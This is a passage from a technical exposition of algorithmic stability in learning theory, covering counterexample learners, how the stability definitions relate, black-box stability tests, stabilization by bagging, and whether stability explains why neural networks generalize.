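| Hypothesis | yes | majority | – | memorizer | memorizer | majority |
| On-average | all-or-nothing | all-or-nothing | parity | – | parity | parity |
| Error, every sample | yes | – | parity | memorizer | parity | parity |
| Error, mean | – | majority | parity | memorizer | parity | parity |

The memorizing learner changes its predictions only at its training inputs, so its risk and its loss at fresh points stay the same even though its generalization gap is large.

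The all-or-nothing rule applies the fractional-part rule from the section on error stability at every sample size. When all labels are 1, it classifies every point correctly on half of the samples and incorrectly on the other half. Its training error equals its risk on every sample, so its on-average constant is 0. But half of all replacements change its prediction, and each of these changes its risk by 1, so the mean absolute change in risk is 1/2.

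### The majority learner

The majority learner shows that the average definitions do not imply the worst-case ones. Given a sample of zeros and ones, it predicts the more common value for every new point, under the 0-1 loss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the example from Kutin and Niyogi.

With 101 examples, a replacement can change the answer only if the other 100 split exactly 50 to 50. When each example is 1 with probability 0.1, as in the averaging example, the chance that a replacement changes the answer is about 1 in 10²⁴. This probability is both the hypothesis-stability constant and the pointwise constant, but the uniform-stability constant is still 1.

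For fair coin flips, replacing one flip changes the answer with probability 0.04 at n = 101, and this probability falls like 1/√n. Fair flips are close to the worst case, so the average definitions hold with constants of order 1/√n under every distribution. More generally, Kutin and Niyogi state that for ERM over a finite class, if a single model has the lowest risk, the probability that a replacement changes the learned model falls exponentially in n.

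Choosing a better deterministic learner does not remove the discrepancy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a weaker condition than uniform stability. It still takes the worst case over samples, but it measures the change in loss only at the removed example. This problem has only two models, and switching between them changes the loss at every example. A constant below 1 therefore forces the learner to return the same model on every sample, as it does for uniform stability under the 0-1 loss. Such a learner fails completely when every example has the other value, so every deterministic learner that succeeds on this very easy problem is unstable in the worst case.

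Randomization solves this. Let the learner return 1 with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the share of ones goes from 1/2 − 1/√n to 1/2 + 1/√n. Replacing an example changes that probability by at most 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for 10,000 examples, so the expected loss is uniformly stable. The learner still succeeds because it randomizes only when the sample is close to a tie, where its risk is usually within order 1/√n of the best possible.

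### Does hypothesis stability imply error stability?

Bousquet and Elisseeff remark that hypothesis stability implies error stability. This is true if both are averages over samples, as in the map. It doesn't hold under their definitions, because their error stability limits the change in risk on every sample, while their hypothesis stability limits only an average over samples, which can be small even if the change is large on a few of them.

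The majority learner, with ties going to 0, shows that hypothesis stability does not imply error stability in the remove-one setting. When each example is 1 with probability 0.1, deleting a one from a sample with 51 ones and 50 zeros changes the risk from 0.9 to 0.1. The error-stability constant is therefore at least 0.8 at n = 101, while the hypothesis-stability constant is below 10⁻²⁴. As n grows through odd values, the error-stability constant stays at 0.8 and the hypothesis-stability constant goes to 0.

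Smooth algorithms can violate the claimed ordering too, though less severely. For the average of 100 zeros and ones, the largest change in risk was 0.0179, about 27 times the hypothesis-stability constant.

The mistake does not affect the main results of the 2002 paper, because its generalization bounds do not use error stability. Uniform stability remains the strongest of the four definitions because it implies error stability directly.

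Two weaker versions of the remark are correct. The first allows exceptions, as Kearns and Ron's definition does. By Markov's inequality, if an algorithm has hypothesis stability β_hyp, the probability that its risk changes by t or more is at most β_hyp/t. For example, when β_hyp = 0.0001, the risk changes by 0.01 or more with probability at most 1 per cent.

The second version compares expected risks. With error stability in this sense, Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári give an ordering for algorithms that ignore the order of their examples:

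error ≤ hypothesis ≤ root mean square ≤ uniform.

The third constant is the root-mean-square change in loss at a fresh point. The ordering, stated for removal, also holds for replacement, where the first constant is always 0 because S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ have the same distribution and so the same expected risk. In the averaging example, the four replace-one constants are 0, 0.00066, 0.0026 and 0.0199. The root mean square is larger than the gap of 0.0018 in this example, but it does not bound the gap in general, as the memorizing learner shows.

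### The parity learner

On-average stability lets positive and negative changes cancel, and the mixed memorizer of an earlier section exploited this by ignoring its data on half of its samples. An algorithm that fits its data well can be just as unstable in absolute terms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this with a parity learner, again for zeros and ones and two constant predictions. It works as follows:

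1. If the share of ones is above 1/2 + √(ln 4/(2n)), return 1.
2. If the share is below 1/2 − √(ln 4/(2n)), return 0.
3. Otherwise return 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

The third step chooses erratically only when both models fit the sample almost equally well, so the learner's training error is always within √(2 ln 4/n) of the minimum, a margin of about 0.017 for 10,000 examples. Because there are only two models, uniform convergence keeps the training error close to the risk. The parity learner is therefore consistent under every distribution, and by the renaming identity it has good on-average stability.

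Let the examples be fair coin flips. In large samples, the third step applies about 90 per cent of the time. When it does, half of all replacements change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, which switches the answer and changes the loss at every test point by 1. The pointwise constant is therefore about 0.45 however large n is, while the on-average constant is about 0.001 for 10,000 examples. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a lower bound of 1/4 for the remove-one version. The figure of 0.45 uses the normal approximation instead of their general inequality.) The models before and after the replacement both have risk 1/2, so the error-stability constant is 0 on every sample.

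This instability can make the leave-one-out error a poor estimate of the risk. If the number of ones is odd, deleting a 1 makes it even, so the learner predicts 0 for the deleted 1. Deleting a 0 leaves the number odd, so the learner predicts 1 for the deleted 0. Apart from a few samples at the edge of the band, every test fails and the leave-one-out error is 1. If the number of ones is even, every test succeeds and the error is 0. The risk is 1/2 in both cases. On about nine samples in ten, the leave-one-out error is therefore off by 1/2, while the training error is accurate to within about 0.01.

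For a given sample, all these changes in loss have the same sign. They cancel only between samples with an odd number of ones and samples with an even number. The parity learner would therefore also violate an intermediate condition that averages the signed changes over the n positions and takes the absolute value before averaging over samples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the definition cannot be strengthened even this far.

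### Averaging over positions

In the map, the stability constant must hold for each position i. If an algorithm ignores the order of its examples, all positions are equivalent. Otherwise, the average over positions can be small even if one position is highly influential.

In another example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the data are numbers in [0, 1], and a model is either a number in that range or 2. The loss is 1 if the test number equals the model and 0 otherwise. The learner returns the first training number if it occurs only once in the sample, and 2 otherwise. This learner is consistent, and its training error is never more than 1/n above the minimum.

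Suppose the data come from a continuous distribution, so that no number repeats. Deleting the first example changes the loss at that example from 1 to 0, while deleting any other example changes nothing. For n = 100, the average change over positions is therefore 0.01, although the change at the first position is 1. The memorized example contributes only 1/n to the training error, so the average over positions accurately reflects the generalization gap.

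### Removal versus replacement

For definitions that test at the changed example, removal and replacement are in general incomparable, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note. The reason is that removal also changes the sample size. Let rₙ be the algorithm's expected risk after n examples and Gₙ its expected gap. The remove-one counterpart of on-average stability is the expected leave-one-out error minus the expected training error, in absolute value. The first of these is rₙ₋₁ and the second is rₙ − Gₙ, so

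(1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = Gₙ + (rₙ₋₁ − rₙ).

Under replacement, the result is Gₙ alone, up to sign. The two versions differ by exactly one step of the learning curve, which can hide a gap or make one appear where none exists.

Consider the learner that memorizes when n is even and does the opposite when n is odd. For even n, its gap is 1, but its risk rises from 0 to 1 when the last example is added, so the sum is 1 + (0 − 1) = 0 and doesn't reveal the gap. The reverse case is an algorithm that ignores its data and returns a perfect model for even n and an always-wrong model for odd n. Its gap is 0. Its replace-one constant is 0 and its remove-one constant is 1 under every definition in the map, so replace-one stability doesn't imply remove-one stability under any of them.

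Uniform stability under deletion with constant β implies uniform stability under replacement with constant at most 2β, because a uniform bound covers every test point, whether or not it is in the sample. Hypothesis stability and mean error stability carry over with the same factor of 2, because a fresh test point is outside the sample both when one example is deleted and when another is added. Pointwise hypothesis stability doesn't carry over, so Elisseeff and colleagues switched to replacement when they corrected the 2002 bound on the training error.

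For most practical algorithms, the remove-one and replace-one constants differ only slightly. In the averaging example, the remove-one constant at the changed example is 0.001809 and the replace-one constant is 0.0018. The difference of 0.000009 is how much one more example lowers the expected risk.

For ERM, Rakhlin and colleagues show that the remove-one and replace-one versions are always close. Deleting an example changes the lowest training error in the class by at most M/n. Since the expected leave-one-out error is the expected risk after n − 1 examples, the remove-one constant at n is within M/n of the replace-one constant at n − 1. The loss of ERM at an example also never falls when that example is deleted, so signed and absolute means agree under removal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can therefore prove that the absolute change in ERM's loss at the removed example, averaged over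 positions, goes to 0 under every distribution if and only if ERM is universally consistent and its training error is universally accurate.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' characterization of all learnable problems is harder to transfer from replacing an example to removing one. The replace-one version relies on a stable learner that trains on only the first √n examples. Deleting any one of 10,000 examples, even an unused one, leaves 9,999, so the learner trains on 99 instead of 100, and its model may change completely. For removal, they prove only a version with signed averages and leave open whether a stronger one holds.

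Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári prefer removing examples to replacing them when measuring stability, because a user with a fixed sample can delete examples from it but needs extra data or assumptions to replace them.

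## Can stability be tested, and does it explain neural networks?

For many algorithms, including most neural networks used in practice, nobody has derived a useful stability constant. The alternative is to measure stability by deleting a training example, retraining and comparing the two models.

Stability under the average definitions can be estimated from data. To estimate hypothesis stability at sample size n, one can split a large data set into blocks of n examples, train on each block with and without its last example, and average the absolute change in loss at fresh points. The blocks are independent, so the average approaches the true constant as the number of blocks grows.

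For uniform stability, the same experiment gives only a lower bound on the constant. A change of 0.3 proves that the constant is at least 0.3, but an untested sample may produce a larger change. For example, when one label is clearly more common, the experiment will almost never show that the majority rule's constant is 1.

Even the average constants take a lot of data to measure. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, n = 1,000, and we want 95 per cent confidence that the hypothesis-stability constant is at most 1/n. If no block shows any change, we still need about 3,000 blocks, or 3 million examples. We could instead use those examples as a test set to estimate a single model's risk to within 0.0007.

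### What a black-box test can certify

Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, asked how well any test could do without assumptions about the algorithm or the data. Their definition resembles hypothesis stability but compares predictions instead of losses. An algorithm is (ε, ν)-stable if deleting one training example changes the prediction at a fresh input by more than ε with probability at most ν. (They write δ for ν.)

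The tester can train on real, resampled or simulated data, choose the random seeds, evaluate the trained models at any inputs, and use the results of earlier runs to design later ones, but she cannot read the algorithm's code. Her test is valid if the probability of wrongly certifying stability is at most α for every unstable combination of algorithm and distribution.

Suppose she has N labelled examples and plenty of unlabelled inputs. If the true probability of a large change is ν\*, any valid test certifies a stable algorithm with probability at most

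α((1 − ν\*)/(1 − ν))^(N/n).

The table gives this limit for α = ν = 0.1.

| Data available, N/n | No large changes, ν\* = 0 | Large changes 5 per cent of the time, ν\* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

With N = n, even a perfectly stable algorithm passes only 11 per cent of the time, barely more often than an unstable one is allowed to. Resampling cannot raise this rate. In every case in the table, the simple test that splits the data into blocks and counts large changes reaches the limit.

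The proof starts with an algorithm that has ν\* = 0 and a response value y\* that the test never feeds to it. It then modifies the distribution so that a sample of size n contains y\* with probability slightly above ν, and modifies the algorithm so that its predictions jump whenever a sample of size n contains y\*. The new algorithm is unstable, so a valid test certifies it as stable with probability at most α. But N examples contain no y\* with probability about (1 − ν)^(N/n), and then every run gives the same result as it would with the original algorithm. The test can therefore certify the original algorithm with probability at most about α/(1 − ν)^(N/n).

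Knowing that the algorithm returns only linear models hardly helps, because the instability is in the training procedure and not in the models.

This proof needs infinitely many possible data values, so that the tester is unlikely to come across y\*. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the result to data with finitely many possible values and to limited computing. If the tester can train on only B examples in total, counting repeats, the same limit holds with B/n in place of N/n, however much data she has. Five full training runs thus give at most a 17 per cent chance of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm at α = ν = 0.1. Here the algorithm can be unstable for only a small share of random seeds, which the tester is likely to miss.

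Luo and Barber conclude that exhaustive search is essentially the only valid way to test stability with limited data. This is feasible for very small problems. If each example consists of one yes-or-no feature and one yes-or-no label, there are four possible examples and only 176,851 different samples of size 100, ignoring order. A tester could try them all and even compute the uniform-stability constant of a deterministic algorithm. But even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels have about 10²³⁶ possible values, far too many to search.

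These limits are compatible with Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári's claim that average stability constants can be estimated from a finite sample. The estimate is reliable when the available data far exceed the sample size n at which stability is being estimated. Someone with 100,000 examples can learn a lot about an algorithm's stability at n = 1,000, but almost nothing certain about its stability at n = 100,000, which is usually the size that matters. Extrapolating to larger n requires an assumption about how stability changes with n, and any assumption that it changes smoothly fails for learners that behave differently for even and odd n.

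Luo and Barber did not extend their limits to definitions based on losses, such as hypothesis stability, so it remains open whether the limits apply there. It is also open whether a weaker property is easier to test. Kim and Barber suggest that it may be easier to test whether the algorithm is stable on the data at hand when one more random example arrives.

### Stability from averaging over subsamples

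One can modify an algorithm to guarantee its stability instead of testing for it. Bagging does this by training the algorithm on many random subsamples and averaging the predictions. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) proves that bagging stabilizes any algorithm whose predictions lie between 0 and 1.

In their definition, an algorithm is (ε, ν)-stable if, for every data set and every test input x,

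(1/n) Σᵢ P(|f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)| > ε) ≤ ν,

where f₋ᵢ is the model trained without example i and the probability is over the algorithm's random seed. This takes the worst case over data sets and test inputs, but averages over the position of the deleted example.

Let p be the probability that a given example is in a subsample. If one averages over all possible subsamples, bagging is (ε, ν)-stable whenever

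νε² ≥ p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

With n = 1,000 and subsamples of half the data, at most about 10 per cent of the examples can each change a given prediction by more than 0.05. In *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, Barber and Samworth (2026) bound the mean squared change in the prediction by the same right-hand side.

The proof is short if each example enters the subsample independently with probability p. Let g be the base algorithm's prediction on a random subsample. Deleting example i restricts the average to subsamples without it, which changes the bagged prediction by the covariance between g and the presence of example i, divided by 1 − p. The squared correlations of g with n independent variables add up to at most 1, and the variance of g is at most 1/4. The squared changes therefore add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)), so only a few examples can have a large effect on a prediction.

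The largest possible effect of a single example is p, because only a fraction p of the subsamples contain it. The next table compares the two limits for n = 10,000.

| Subsample size | Root-mean-square change over deleted examples | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 9,000 | 0.015 | 0.9 |

Training on a small subsample also gives uniform stability, but using only 1 per cent of the data usually reduces accuracy. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, found that requiring average-case stability limits the achievable accuracy less than requiring worst-case stability does, and that the difference varies greatly between problems.

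The average-case guarantee does not bound the generalization gap. Soloff and colleagues show this with a memorizer that predicts 1 on its training inputs and 0 elsewhere. With half-size subsamples, the bagged version predicts 1/2 on its training inputs and 0 elsewhere. If every correct response is 1 and the loss is absolute distance, the training error is 1/2 and the risk is 1. Deleting an example changes the prediction only at that example's input. At any fixed input, at most one of the n deletions therefore changes the prediction, so the algorithm easily satisfies the definition.

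Bagging does guarantee hypothesis stability for any loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, so its leave-one-out error is accurate in large samples. When each subsample contains half the examples and the loss is absolute distance, the earlier hypothesis-stability bound puts the leave-one-out error within 0.55 of the risk for 10,000 examples and within 0.17 for a million, with 95 per cent confidence.

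In practice, one can average over only a limited number of subsamples, which adds random error. With 1,000 subsamples, ε in the theorem rises by about 0.09 if ν may rise by 0.05. Limiting the rise in ε to 0.01 would take about 88,000 training runs.

Barber and Samworth extend the method to other changes in the data and other ways of averaging, such as training on many copies of the data with random noise added. If the data are numbers between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard Cauchy distribution, the mean squared change in the averaged output from corrupting one randomly chosen number is at most 1/(2n). The noise is then about as large as the data, so this can also reduce accuracy.

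They also show that the effect is much stronger than privacy alone would imply. A privacy argument is based on how well someone could tell from a random subsample whether example i was in the data. For half-size subsamples, it gives a bound of 0.25 on the mean squared change, whereas the bagging theorem gives 0.000025 at n = 10,000.

### The random-label objection

Most neural networks are trained once on all the data, so the bagging theorem does not apply to them. Stability still looked like a promising explanation of why they generalize. As Zhao notes, uniform convergence bounds can be valid but loose for models that fit their training data exactly, and stability does not depend on the size of the model class.

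Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) raised a serious objection in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of standard image data sets with random ones and trained ordinary networks with the same procedure used for the real labels. The networks still fit the training labels, although nothing they learned could help them predict the labels of new images.

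If a network fits a sample whose labels are drawn uniformly at random from ten classes, its training error is 0 and its risk is 0.9, so its expected gap is 0.9. Uniform stability bounds the expected gap by γ, so the training procedure must have γ ≥ 0.9. But γ does not depend on the data distribution, so the same constant applies when the labels are correct. Every bound that uses only γ is therefore at least 0.9, even for a network that misclassifies only 5 per cent of new images.

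Switching from the 0-1 loss to the ramp loss does not help. A network that fits random labels with a sufficient margin has ramp loss 0 on its training data, while its ramp loss on fresh data is at least its error rate of 0.9.

Stability might still explain why networks generalize with correct labels but not random ones, because random labels take longer to fit and stability bounds for gradient descent grow with training time. The bound for correct labels could therefore be smaller. However, Zhang and colleagues found that random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, which makes this explanation unlikely.

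Another option is to exclude incorrectly labelled images from the worst case. The constant would then cover only samples that could occur under the true labelling, and the argument above would no longer imply that it is large. But a proof would have to use some property of the true labels, which the usual stability proofs for gradient descent do not.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite the 2017 experiment among several "meaningful negative results" on whether classical explanations apply to practical networks, alongside some positive ones. They add that, without assumptions about the problem, theory can guarantee that a learner fits its training data or that its gap is small, but apparently not both. A network that fits any labels is guaranteed to fit its training data, so a small gap must depend on the data.

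### Definitions that depend on the data

The objection does not apply to on-average stability, whose constant can be 0.9 for random labels and 0.05 for correct ones. But this constant equals the expected generalization gap, so bounding it still requires another method.

In *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018) derived stability bounds that depend on the data through quantities such as the risk and the curvature of the loss at the starting point of training. A starting point with low risk and little curvature gives a better bound, so the bounds can help in choosing among networks already trained on related tasks.

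When a network is trained from scratch, the loss and curvature at initialization cannot distinguish correct labels from random ones. If the distribution of initial weights is symmetric across the ten output units, the average loss and curvature at an image, taken over initializations, do not depend on its label. Any difference in the bound must come from other terms, such as the risk after training.

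Deng, He and Su (2021), in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability*, let the constant depend on both the deleted example and the test point. Kim and Barber describe this as a "functional description" of stability. In the notation used here, the condition is

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)| ≤ β(zᵢ, z).

The idea is that deleting a picture of a cat from the training set mostly affects predictions on similar pictures. Suppose a deletion changes the loss by 0.2 on the 1 per cent of test points most like the deleted example, and by 0.0001 on the rest. The uniform-stability constant is 0.2, but the average change over test points is only 0.0021. The main stability term in the bound uses this average and takes the worst case only over which example is deleted.

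The average alone is not enough, because it is 0 for a memorizer. Deng and colleagues therefore also assume that the largest change is at most of order 1/n. A network that can fit random labels at every sample size violates this assumption if it must hold for samples with random labels. Their definition describes how an example's influence varies between test points, but it does not fully answer the objection, because it still takes the worst case over samples.

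A more recent approach is to look for properties of the trained network that imply stability. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks that fit their data exactly with the smallest possible parameter norm, and relates their stability to that of a sub-network. If the sub-network's constant is n^(−a), the gap goes to 0 for any a > 0, but the bound on the variance of the trained network goes to 0 only if a > 1/2. These results give conditions under which a network would be stable, but someone still has to check that the conditions hold in practice.

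### What measurements on networks show

In 2015, Hardt and colleagues tracked the distance between the parameters of two networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* repeats this kind of experiment for two common momentum methods. The two runs each train on 80 per cent of a data set, with one training example changed between them. The distance grows with both the step size and the amount of momentum, but the model is logistic regression, so the results are weak evidence about networks.

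Measuring outputs instead of parameters avoids the problem that different parameters can give the same predictions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a small network on a data set of concrete strength, leaving out one example at a time, and recorded its output on a fixed input. The outputs varied so much across random seeds that their distributions looked very similar whichever example was left out. The effect of individual examples became visible only after averaging over many seeds.

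If the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds and deleting an example shifts its mean by 0.001, it takes about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to the size of that shift.

The choice of seeds also affects what such an experiment measures. The 2025 experiment used independent seeds for the full and reduced data. Kim and Barber's main definition uses the same seed for both, which removes the variation that comes only from the seed.

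Formulas could eventually replace some of the retraining. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula for the effect of deleting an example, using operators that describe how training changes a network's predictions. The formula includes the operator for the run without that example, so it does not on its own remove the need to analyse a second run.

None of these experiments provides a nontrivial generalization bound, and an example shows how hard that would be. A network trained on 50,000 images might have a training error of 0 and an expected test error of 5 per cent. If the same procedure can also fit random labels from ten classes, uniform stability gives a bound of at least 0.9.

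Pointwise hypothesis stability does no better at 95 per cent confidence. Under replacement, its constant is at least the expected gap, here 0.05. Even if someone measured the constant exactly and found 0.05, the second-moment bound would be about 1.7, above the largest possible error rate of 1. The bound would be informative only if the constant were below about 0.017.

On-average stability equals the expected generalization gap, so measuring it would give the correct value, 0.05. But a test set of 10,000 images bounds the trained network's risk to within about 0.012 at the same confidence, without retraining.
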